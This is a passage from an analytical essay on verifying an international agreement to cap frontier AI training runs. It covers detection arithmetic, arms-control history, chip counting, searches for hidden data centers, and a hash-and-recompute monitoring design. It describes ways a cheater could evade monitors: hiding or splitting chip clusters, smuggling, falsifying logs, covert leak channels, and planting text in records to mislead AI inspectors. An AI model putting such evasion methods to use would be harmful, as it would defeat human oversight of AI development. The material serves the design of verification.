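[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint value of having a deal, G is the cheater's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss. It includes λ because a successful program also ends the deal, once everyone can see the new weapon.

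Suppose that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1, and a secret program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each month. Monitoring then has to catch at least 33 percent of unfinished attempts each month. If faster chips raise the monthly chance of success to 20 percent, the minimum rises to 88 percent. A duty to declare would also make S smaller, because both sides would still be paying for the race. But it would make G smaller too, because a cheater could have done the same run openly and gains only surprise by hiding it.

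Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected side could allow more access until the chance of detection was high enough. In practice, beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting side learns so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would rather exploit them than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than is safe to give.

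One case is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected.

Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how far the country's stocks of war material had dwindled, and British resistance helped defeat proposals to limit armies and air forces. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. A large data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but it is much easier to hide what the data center is computing.

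### Two properties of a technology

The technology partly determines how much access a deal needs and how much harm that access does. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

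| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since the 1970s: a "dead zone" with almost no deals |

Nuclear inspections are intrusive, but states accept them because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial work. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider security concern. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, the main agreement in the dead zone, still has no standing inspection system.

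Permitted and forbidden AI runs are hard to tell apart, because a company can switch the same chips from one to the other by changing the software. Civilian and military uses are also highly integrated, because one cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the military. Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. That seems right for the buildings, but the work inside them is much closer to biotechnology.

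Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to fail. But they discuss military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in source code, and the 24 technologies they cover exclude components such as microprocessors. Compliance with a duty to declare is also easier to check, because the inspecting side has to find out only whether a run is large and whether the other state declared it, not whether the model is for civilian or military use.

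How hard a technology is to monitor can change over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed partly because it required inspections. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and looked different from space rockets, so Washington dropped its demand for inspections. Two rival governments could deliberately separate large training runs from other AI work by allowing declared runs only at sites that do nothing else. Monitors there would learn little about customers or the military. Companies would dislike the rule because they save money by moving chips between training models and serving customers as demand changes.

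Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest regulating how states use technologies in the dead zone rather than what they build. They acknowledge that the other side could then respond only after the damage was done. That could be too late if the technology is a model that might escape human control.

### How doubt leads to more doubt

Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access to its data centers, which leaves its rival unsure whether the state is complying. The rival government needs the consent of officials and politicians, who point to this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

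Daley's discussion of the demand for more proof draws on Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a history of the nuclear test-ban talks. Measuring an instrument's limits does not determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can therefore present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s show most of this process. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. Moscow called this spying, with some reason. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), American officials also saw inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered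 that his country was "in a relatively weak position."

American doubts grew in 1959, when new data suggested that nuclear tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had thought. The data turned out to be misleading. Some officials would have settled for an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

The United States wanted one inspection for every five seismic events it could not identify, a rule of thumb its chief negotiator explained in a letter held by the State Department (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections, while American estimates could justify up to 20. By late 1962, better instruments had reduced the number of inspections to between 8 and 10.

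That December, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, believing that Dean had already mentioned two to four. Dean denied it. The two sides had talked without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered safeguards against espionage on the way to a site, but admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty. In April 1963 the United States and Britain formally proposed seven inspections. Khrushchev withdrew his offer in July, which ended hopes of including underground tests in that year's treaty.

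The difference between three and seven inspections did matter. Suppose that five of 60 unidentified events in a year were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would catch at least one test 23 percent of the time, and seven would do so 47 percent of the time. Under the first set of invented stakes used earlier for a secret training run, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 44 percent, so seven inspections would be enough and three would not. Under the winner-takes-all stakes, the chance would have to reach 95 percent, which would take 27 inspections. Seismology could improve the odds of detection, but it could not measure the stakes for either government.

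The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) recorded that, with better technology, three inspections a year could detect as much by 1965 as seven could have in 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, still objected that a few inspections would make little difference, because secret tests could be too small for anyone to notice and ask for an inspection. This was a real technical point, but the Chiefs had also argued in 1963 that the country needed an energetic testing program to stay ahead, and more inspections would not have answered that objection.

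Daley's account only partly fits this history, because doubt does not always lead to higher demands, at least while leaders want a deal. Washington lowered its demand from 20 inspections to seven as detection improved, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

AI could make it harder to limit what inspectors learn from declared data. Seismic readings, which are used to monitor nuclear tests, reveal little besides explosions and earthquakes, but AI could combine a series of reports on chip use with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to work out when a company runs its experiments and how reliable its hardware is. The inspecting side could also keep the reports and analyze them again with a better model in two years. Better analysis would help it catch cheating but also give the inspected side more reason to withhold data.

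### What a declaration would contain

Daley lists information that a monitor might want, including the number of chips, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. Daley does not draft a declaration, but the table adapts this list into a possible declaration form.

| Item | What the other side could check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Company and responsible official | Whom to question | Which companies matter most to the state |
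| Location | Whether satellites or inspectors see a matching site | A target for sabotage |
| Number, type and connection of chips | How fast the run could finish | Hardware bottlenecks and, for China, how well American export controls work |
| Start and expected end | How much warning there is | The likely release date of the next model |
| Planned number of operations | How far the run exceeds the threshold | The company's budget and ambitions |
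| Share of the chips' full speed achieved | Whether the operations match the chips and dates | The company's engineering skill |
| Kind of training and the model it starts from | Whether several smaller runs add up to a large one | The company's research strategy |
| Interruptions and changes | Whether chips moved to other work | How reliable the hardware and power supply are |

Leaving a single item out of a declaration can create a lot of doubt about the size of a run. Suppose a company declares a run of 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips like the H100. If the chips run at 40 percent of full speed, it should take 58 days. But companies may want to keep that percentage secret, because it shows how well their engineers use the hardware. Without it, the other side knows only that 50,000 chips ran for 58 days. They would have done 5 × 10²⁵ operations at 20 percent of full speed and 1.25 × 10²⁶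 at 50 percent, so the other side could not tell whether the run had crossed a threshold of 10²⁶.

The starting model matters because a company could stop a run just below the threshold, save the weights and resume training as a new run. The rule would have to count all the operations used to train a model, including any done at other sites or by other companies. Even a complete count could miss the capability a finished model gains from more time to reason, and experts disagree about whether operations are still the right measure to declare.

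The two sides would give up different secrets. Much about the location and size of American data centers is already public, so China would reveal more by declaring its own. American companies would reveal more about how to train a leading model. Both sides could reveal less to each other by declaring ranges instead of exact figures, or by giving some items only to the joint secretariat. But Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party helps only if both sides trust it to report violations and to keep spies out. After what happened in Iraq, neither government would rule out spies among the secretariat's staff.

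The European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats searching for undeclared runs as a separate task from checking declared ones. The search requires a good estimate of how many chips the other side has.

### Daley's remedies

Daley hopes to slow this cycle of fear and doubt rather than end it. The first remedy, which Daley calls filterability, is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what information leaves the building. Arms control offers a good precedent. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to Coe and Vaynman, American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without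 revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

A training run has no physical shape for a sensor to measure, so a filter for AI monitoring would have to process secret data and release only the answer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated software that does this with private data from several organizations. Harack thinks such methods are probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined attack by the United States or China. Daley also considers it unproven that filtering would work against a hostile state. Even a perfect filter could not stop intelligence analysts from combining its answers with what they already know. A first agreement should therefore require states to declare only a few items, and devices that limit what monitoring reveals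 could allow it to require more later.

Daley also wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. They would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them and publish the margin of error. A panel both sides trust would handle results that might help a cheater. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose two decades of work contributed to the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley proposes much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

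Joint tests would help most with sincere doubts. In 1959 they might have exposed the misleading seismic data sooner, but they would have been less likely to persuade the Joint Chiefs, who had other reasons to keep testing nuclear weapons. Similarly, an American official who wants to win the AI race could accept every test result and still find the remaining risk too high.

The last remedy is to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. Daley suggests monitoring during the run, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with closer inspection and can extend to suspending access to each other's markets. The penalties might deter cheating, but trade measures would rarely stop a run that ends in 29 days. The challenge procedure is more useful for warning. If inspectors could reach a suspicious site within two days,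 and a refusal released the other side from its own duty to declare, a cheater would have to let them in or end the agreement before the run finished.

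## Counting chips and looking for hidden data centers

Inspectors can challenge a suspicious site only if they know it exists. A state that receives the other side's declaration therefore has to find out whether it omits a large cluster of chips. The state can search for the building that houses the cluster, or it can work out how many chips the other side should have and ask where the undeclared ones are.

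*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten, treats the search for hidden data centers as one of three jobs for a control system. The system has to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten examine when the methods for each job stop working as dangerous runs need less computing power. They call this the enforcement breaking point and conclude that the search for existing chips reaches it first. If monitoring fails at a known site, someone can cut the power, and if the tracking of new chips fails, the few factories that make them can stop production, but a hidden data center can't be shut down until someone finds it.

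The paper's confidence about known sites and new chips is too high for a US–China deal, because it doesn't cover how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. But one of its points is encouraging for a quick deal. If every new chip goes to a monitored site from the first day, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once.

### How fast a hidden cluster could work

Suppose a state owns chips equivalent to 2 million H100s and hides either 5 percent or 1 percent of them. The table shows how soon the hidden chips could complete training runs of different sizes if each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as assumed earlier. It also assumes that the other side needs a week to respond.

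| Hidden chips | Size of run | Time to complete | Latest useful discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (5 percent) | 10²⁶ | 29 days | Day 22 |
| 100,000 (5 percent) | 10²⁵ | 3 days | Before the run starts |
| 100,000 (5 percent) | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | Before the run starts |
| 20,000 (1 percent) | 10²⁶ | 145 days | Day 138 |
| 20,000 (1 percent) | 10²⁵ | 14 days | Day 7 |
| 20,000 (1 percent) | 10²⁴ | 35 hours | Before the run starts |

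With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the inspecting side has three weeks to find the larger cluster and more than four months to find the smaller one. With a limit of 10²⁴, which one treaty draft proposes, it has to find either cluster before anyone uses it. That is possible if the other side has to build a new site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, so satellites could detect the construction long before the first run. If a cluster was already running in an old factory when the deal began, there would be no construction for satellites to detect.

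These times also get shorter as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the 20,000 hidden chips could match the result of the 145-day run in about 48 days if they started a year later.

The hidden chips need not be in one place. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's large data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, so a single site with all the hidden chips would be about half that size. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips would each draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

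### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellite images are the fastest method, because a state can begin with pictures it already has. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations distinguish AI data centers when seen from above. But Epoch usually has to know roughly where to look, and it gets many of its leads from permits and company documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that some sites are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them, and the same would be true of a secret government site.

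Cooling equipment reveals a large site but not a small one. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but would need a row of cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so several beside a building that small would look unusual. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

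The evidence for a detection limit of around 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from one open-source classifier, which recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) mentions underwater data centers as one kind that the usual searches would struggle to find.

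Heat images can show whether a building is in use, so they would be useful for checking a site that the other side says is idle. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises them as a way to see when a data center goes live, though the company sells the images.

Neither kind of image gives a good count of the chips inside. Epoch estimates a site's power from the size and number of its cooling fans, and the true cooling capacity may be twice or half the estimate. A declared data center is therefore a good place to hide undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that the inspected side could mix them in with declared servers, put them in a secret room, or, during an inspection, move them to areas inspectors have already checked.

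Electricity records take longer to get, because a state needs the help of the other side's utilities or a spy inside them. Analysts would look for a heavy load that barely changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, almost 80 times what the 100,000 hidden chips would draw. A cheater could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

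The records are most useful when combined with images. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse but draws as much power as a smelter is worth inspecting.

### Customs, sales and production records

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. Most data centers do no AI work, some hold classified government networks, and a state could probably hide a site of 5,000 chips if it had the chips. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so it is easier to find out how many exist. The calculation is simple:

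missing chips = chips made at home + net imports − chips scrapped − chips declared

Customs and sales data show how many chips a country has imported. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), an early list of monitoring methods, included customs data alongside infrared images and energy monitoring. Suppliers of other data center equipment could also help, since a hidden site needs much more than chips.

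Public records leave many chips unaccounted for. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million untraced. The hidden 100,000 chips would easily fit within that million.

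Governments could narrow the gap by getting the manufacturers' own records. The United States can demand Nvidia's sales records and ask Taiwan for TSMC's, but China can do neither and would have to rely on copies from the United States. For China to trust the count of American chips, its inspectors would need to compare those copies with factory records and with the chips themselves.

Smuggling makes the count of China's chips less reliable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. One year's smuggling could therefore have supplied the entire hidden cluster. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters that they used foreign shell companies and relabeled shipments as tea or toys.

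Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates total smuggling in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and from evidence of sales inside China. Every successfully smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates can be checked against each other. Epoch also cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that the Malaysian data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported from Nvidia. Inspectors under an agreement would make the same comparison between imports and the chips actually on site.

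Even an honest Chinese government might not know how many smuggled chips its companies have. The companies would hesitate to report them, because American prosecutors could use their reports to find the smugglers. The agreement could offer amnesty for any chip a company declares in the first few weeks. American officials would dislike this, since it would forgive violations of their export controls, but they would learn where the chips are.

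Chinese-made chips are hard for outsiders to count because only the Chinese government can open the factories' records. Outsiders might estimate how many silicon wafers a factory processes, but they would also need to know the yield, the share of chips that work. A factory that processes 5,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 large chips on each, would make 90,000 working chips a month at a yield of 30 percent and 150,000 at 50 percent. Over a year, the difference would be 720,000 chips.

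Another way to count the chips is by the memory inside them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use. None of the three is Chinese, so their exports would limit how many such chips China could finish. China could finish more if its companies had stockpiled memory or learned to make their own.

Computing power rented abroad can be missing from both countries' chip counts. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not the AI company that uses them, according to its *FAQ*. That is sensible for tracking ownership, but a Chinese company could rent 50,000 chips in Malaysia and carry out a large training run without adding to China's total. American companies could do the same. To catch such runs, the countries that host large data centers would have to make cloud companies report any customer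 that rents more than an agreed number of chips. Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would make cloud companies check who their customers are.

### Informants and inspectors

A cluster of 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, technicians and AI engineers, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. A disgruntled employee could come forward on the first day, but recruiting a spy at the right site may take much longer than an interim deal lasts. At present, either government could treat an employee's report to the other side's inspectors as espionage, so the agreement would have to make such reports legal.

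*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important because cheap technical collection and disinformation will overwhelm analysts with noise, and electronic communications may become less secure. But it also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where spies will operate, which would make it harder for the spies to meet their sources.

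On-site counts come last because they require the other side to let inspectors in. Once it does, inspectors could start counting immediately, without waiting for chips that report their own location. Scher and Thiergart therefore argue that physical access can often replace missing technology.

Inspectors would learn more by drawing their random sample of chips from manufacturers' sales records than from the inspected state's declaration. A cheating state will leave its hidden chips off the declaration, so every chip listed there may be where it should be. Hidden chips that were bought legally would still appear in the sales records of a manufacturer such as Nvidia. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from those records and ask to see the chips. If the state had hidden 5 percent of them, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one hidden chip. If it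 had hidden only 1 percent, inspectors would need a sample of 299 for the same chance.

The inspected side could say that a missing chip had failed. Chips do fail, so the agreement would have to require owners to keep failed chips for inspectors to examine. The method also can't find smuggled chips whose serial numbers are recorded under another country, or Chinese-made chips unless Beijing provides complete factory records.

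Inspectors would still have to check declared buildings for unlisted chips. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting the checks that nuclear inspectors use to make sure a building has no hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart also propose moving AI chips into fewer data centers, so there would be fewer places to guard. Owners could keep their chips and use them to serve customers from the new location.

Concentrating chips would also make them easier to attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A government worried about such attacks may prefer to keep its chips scattered even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

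### Spreading the hidden chips over many sites

Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could train a model across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. They think it would gladly pay 30 percent more to do this than to use a single site. Limited bandwidth between sites is becoming less of an obstacle. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth needed for training across distant data centers by a factor of about 100.

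So far, nobody has shown that a network of loosely connected sites can train a leading model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reported in July 2026 that the largest successful decentralized run had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers, but it connected them with its own fast network. A cheater that links a few medium-sized sites with good cables is therefore a more immediate worry than one that spreads its chips across a thousand shipping containers.

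Splitting a cluster makes each site harder to find but gives the other side more sites to find. If each of 20 sites has a 10 percent chance of discovery in a given month, and the chances are independent, the inspecting side has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that month. If the chance for each site is 1 percent, its chance of finding at least one falls to 18 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one engineer who had worked at several sites could reveal them all, and a good method of disguising one site would probably work for the rest.

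### How well have spies counted hidden weapons?

Discussions of hidden chips often cite a median error of 15 percent in intelligence agencies' past counts of secret weapons. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post by Joshua Clymer, gives this figure for assets such as tanks and warheads, but it doesn't identify the estimates behind the figure or explain how anyone learned the true numbers.

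The figure is unlikely to come from an official tally. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* criticizes the American intelligence agencies for not systematically checking how accurate their estimates are. Someone could have compiled the figure from declassified documents, but the result would depend heavily on which cases they chose. Because the figure is a median, half the errors were larger.

Other evidence is mixed. Good Authority reports that American and British estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons technology were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong about half the time. But these estimates mostly concerned which countries were pursuing what, and an intelligence service can be right that a country has a weapons program and still badly misjudge its size.

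Counts of warheads have been less reliable. *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads*, from the Federation of American Scientists, shows that American agencies' estimates of China's arsenal have varied widely. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimates were consistently higher than the others, sometimes far higher. In Cuba in 1962, American intelligence did not detect the smaller warheads at all.

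Chips should be easier to count than warheads, as Clymer expects, because they are commercial products. But the error in the count would have to be much smaller than 15 percent. For a state with 2 million chips, a 15 percent error is 300,000 chips, three times the larger hidden cluster and 15 times the smaller one. Clymer thinks it would be hard to tell whether China had diverted 5 percent of its computing power to secret data centers. Inspectors can use an intelligence estimate to decide where to start, but not to confirm that a declaration is complete.

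The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help, and wants the Commerce Department to track sales of American chips. Both efforts could begin before any agreement and would give Washington a rough count to check China's first declaration against.

### The first month and the first year

In the first month, the two governments could exchange lists of their largest sites, forbid companies to move chips without notice, and compare the lists with satellite images. Washington could collect Nvidia's and TSMC's records and share the relevant parts with Beijing. Both governments could open a channel for informants and offer the amnesty for smuggled chips. Inspectors could begin random counts at the biggest data centers, where they can check the most chips per day.

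A complete count would take about a year. Governments would have to register the chips of thousands of smaller owners, place monitors in the chip factories, persuade other countries to report on foreign customers, and perhaps move chips to fewer sites. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could take one to two years to develop a tamper-proof device that sits beside an existing chip and reports the chip's location. Making and fitting enough of these devices would take about another year.

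The inspecting side doesn't need a complete count to verify a three-month deal. If the deal is meant to prevent a run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors have to rule out hidden clusters of more than about 32,000 chips, which is 1.6 percent of the 2 million in the example. At one site, those chips would draw about 40 megawatts, well above the size at which satellites start to miss data centers. If they were split among seven sites, each site would draw about 6 megawatts, and inspectors would have to depend on sales records and informants to find them in time.

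## Monitors added to existing data centers

Sales records and informants can help a government judge whether its rival has declared all its chips, but they don't show what the declared chips are doing. A company could report a cluster of 100,000 chips, claim to use it only to answer customers' questions, and train a new model on it. Inspectors might notice the training in the company's logs, but the company produces those logs and could alter them. Engineers are therefore designing devices that attach to existing data centers and collect evidence the company can't change without being detected.

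Most of these designs check a random sample of a company's computations by repeating them. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version for training runs in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory, and companies would keep enough records for inspectors to repeat parts of each run and compare the results. This required new software inside the chips, which a rival government would have to trust. More recent designs use separate equipment and usually begin with the easier task of confirming that certain chips only do inference.

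### Cankaya's system, step by step

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a complete design in the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The design assumes the hardest case, in which each government has excellent hackers and its companies help it cheat.

The system depends on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data, and changing a single letter of the data changes the hash. A government that holds a hash can therefore ask for the data months later and tell whether anyone has altered it.

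Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to translate a letter. The system would handle the request as follows:

1. The letter enters the data center, and the translation leaves it, through a cable fitted with a network tap. The tap computes hashes of all the traffic, without picking out the translation, and sends them to both sides.
2. The company stores the traffic itself and keeps a list of what each part of it was.
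3. Days later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random. This time they include the translation.
4. The company feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data center. Computers there check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the letter again, and compare the new translation with the original.
5. If the computers agree that everything matches, they release a short confirmation to both sides. The inspecting side never sees the letter, the translation or the model.

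If the chips had been running a different model, such as one still in training, its translation would probably not match. The two governments would agree on a list of permitted models, so a company could not declare a new and more dangerous one. Daniel Reuter and colleagues have also proposed capping the data and computation behind each record. Reproducing an answer takes at most a few megabytes of input, while reproducing a training run on a trillion words or word fragments would take about a million times as much.

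A match shows which model wrote the translation, but the same permitted model could also be doing forbidden AI research, which is mostly inference too. Cankaya would let the sealed facility run additional programs, including AI inspectors that read the sampled records and judge what the work was for. This is much less reliable than comparing two translations, because someone has to define forbidden research and a company could plant text in its records to mislead the inspectors.

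### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya advises against the alternative of building a monitoring chip that both governments trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts, and that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

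In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own chips and uses them to check the other's. For example, the inspecting side supplies the network tap, so the company will worry that the tap is secretly sending out customer data. To address this, the tap's output passes through a splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused together. The splitter sends one copy to the inspecting side and another to the company, which recomputes the hashes from its own stored traffic to confirm that the tap sent only those hashes.

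The tap could still hide a message in the timing or color of its light pulses. To prevent this, the company converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and sends it on at a different time. The company could alter the hashes in the process, so a second splitter returns a copy for the inspecting side's equipment to check. Both sides must trust the splitters, but these contain no software, and either side can test one in a laboratory at any time.

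The sealed facility applies the same principle with at least three sets of computers, including one from each side and one from a third party. All of them receive the same data, and nothing leaves the facility until their results agree. A set may include fast commercial AI chips that its own supplier doesn't fully trust. A simpler, more secure computer sends those chips the input but not the original result, so they can match it only by doing the calculation.

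Arms control researchers have built a similar system, called CIVET, for nuclear warheads. It analyzes the radiation from a warhead and would show inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

Leaks from the sealed facility would be more serious than those from the rest of the data center. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden radio, sound and power-line signals below a few kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute. The facility therefore has to be small, perhaps three racks, and very heavily guarded.

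### How many records to check

Random checks of records follow the same arithmetic as random checks of chips. If 1 percent of a company's records are false, each check has a 99 percent chance of picking a true one, so the chance that 300 checks catch at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The table gives the chance for other sample sizes.

| Records checked | If 1 percent are false | If 0.1 percent are false |
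|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9 percent | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | almost 100 percent | 95 percent |

The number of checks needed is almost unaffected by the total number of records. Cankaya estimates that a data center with 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day, and 300 checks would be as informative there as at a site a tenth the size. Even if each check took a thousand times as much computation as the original answer, 30,000 checks a day would use less than 0.2 percent of the site's computing power.

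Small samples work because a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid getting caught even once. But they take longer to catch rare cheating. With 300 checks a day and 0.1 percent of records false, the inspecting side needs ten days to have a 95 percent chance of catching a false record. That is a third of the time 100,000 chips would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If software errors or damaged files cause one check in 10,000 to fail when no one is cheating, a site with 300 checks a day will have a false alarm about once a month, and a site with 10,000 will have one about once a day. A government would soon wreck the agreement if it treated every alarm as a violation, but it would miss real cheating if it dismissed them all.

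Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the company can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the data match but the recomputed answer differs, someone has to find out whether the cause was a fault or a lie. If the computers in the sealed facility disagree with each other, the facility releases no output and an investigation begins. The design leaves the two governments to decide how to investigate, and they would need to agree on a procedure and a deadline before the first alarm.

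### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation works best if an honest company's model gives exactly the same output the second time. AI models often don't, because chips round off numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order in which they add them. If a chip keeps only three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large model does billions of such additions, and small differences can eventually change a word in the output.

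If inspectors have to tolerate small differences, a cheater can hide information in them. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that companies record the details that determine the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip was processing together. Other hardware can then reproduce the original result exactly, so the check becomes pass or fail. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of about 4 billion weights, which is far smaller than a leading model, and the software still needs to become much faster.

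A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything about its private data, might eventually replace the sealed facility. One existing method takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. Cankaya estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation, but this assumes that a trend measured on small models continues. Reproducing the exact rounding inside such a proof is also unsolved.

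### Work that leaves no record

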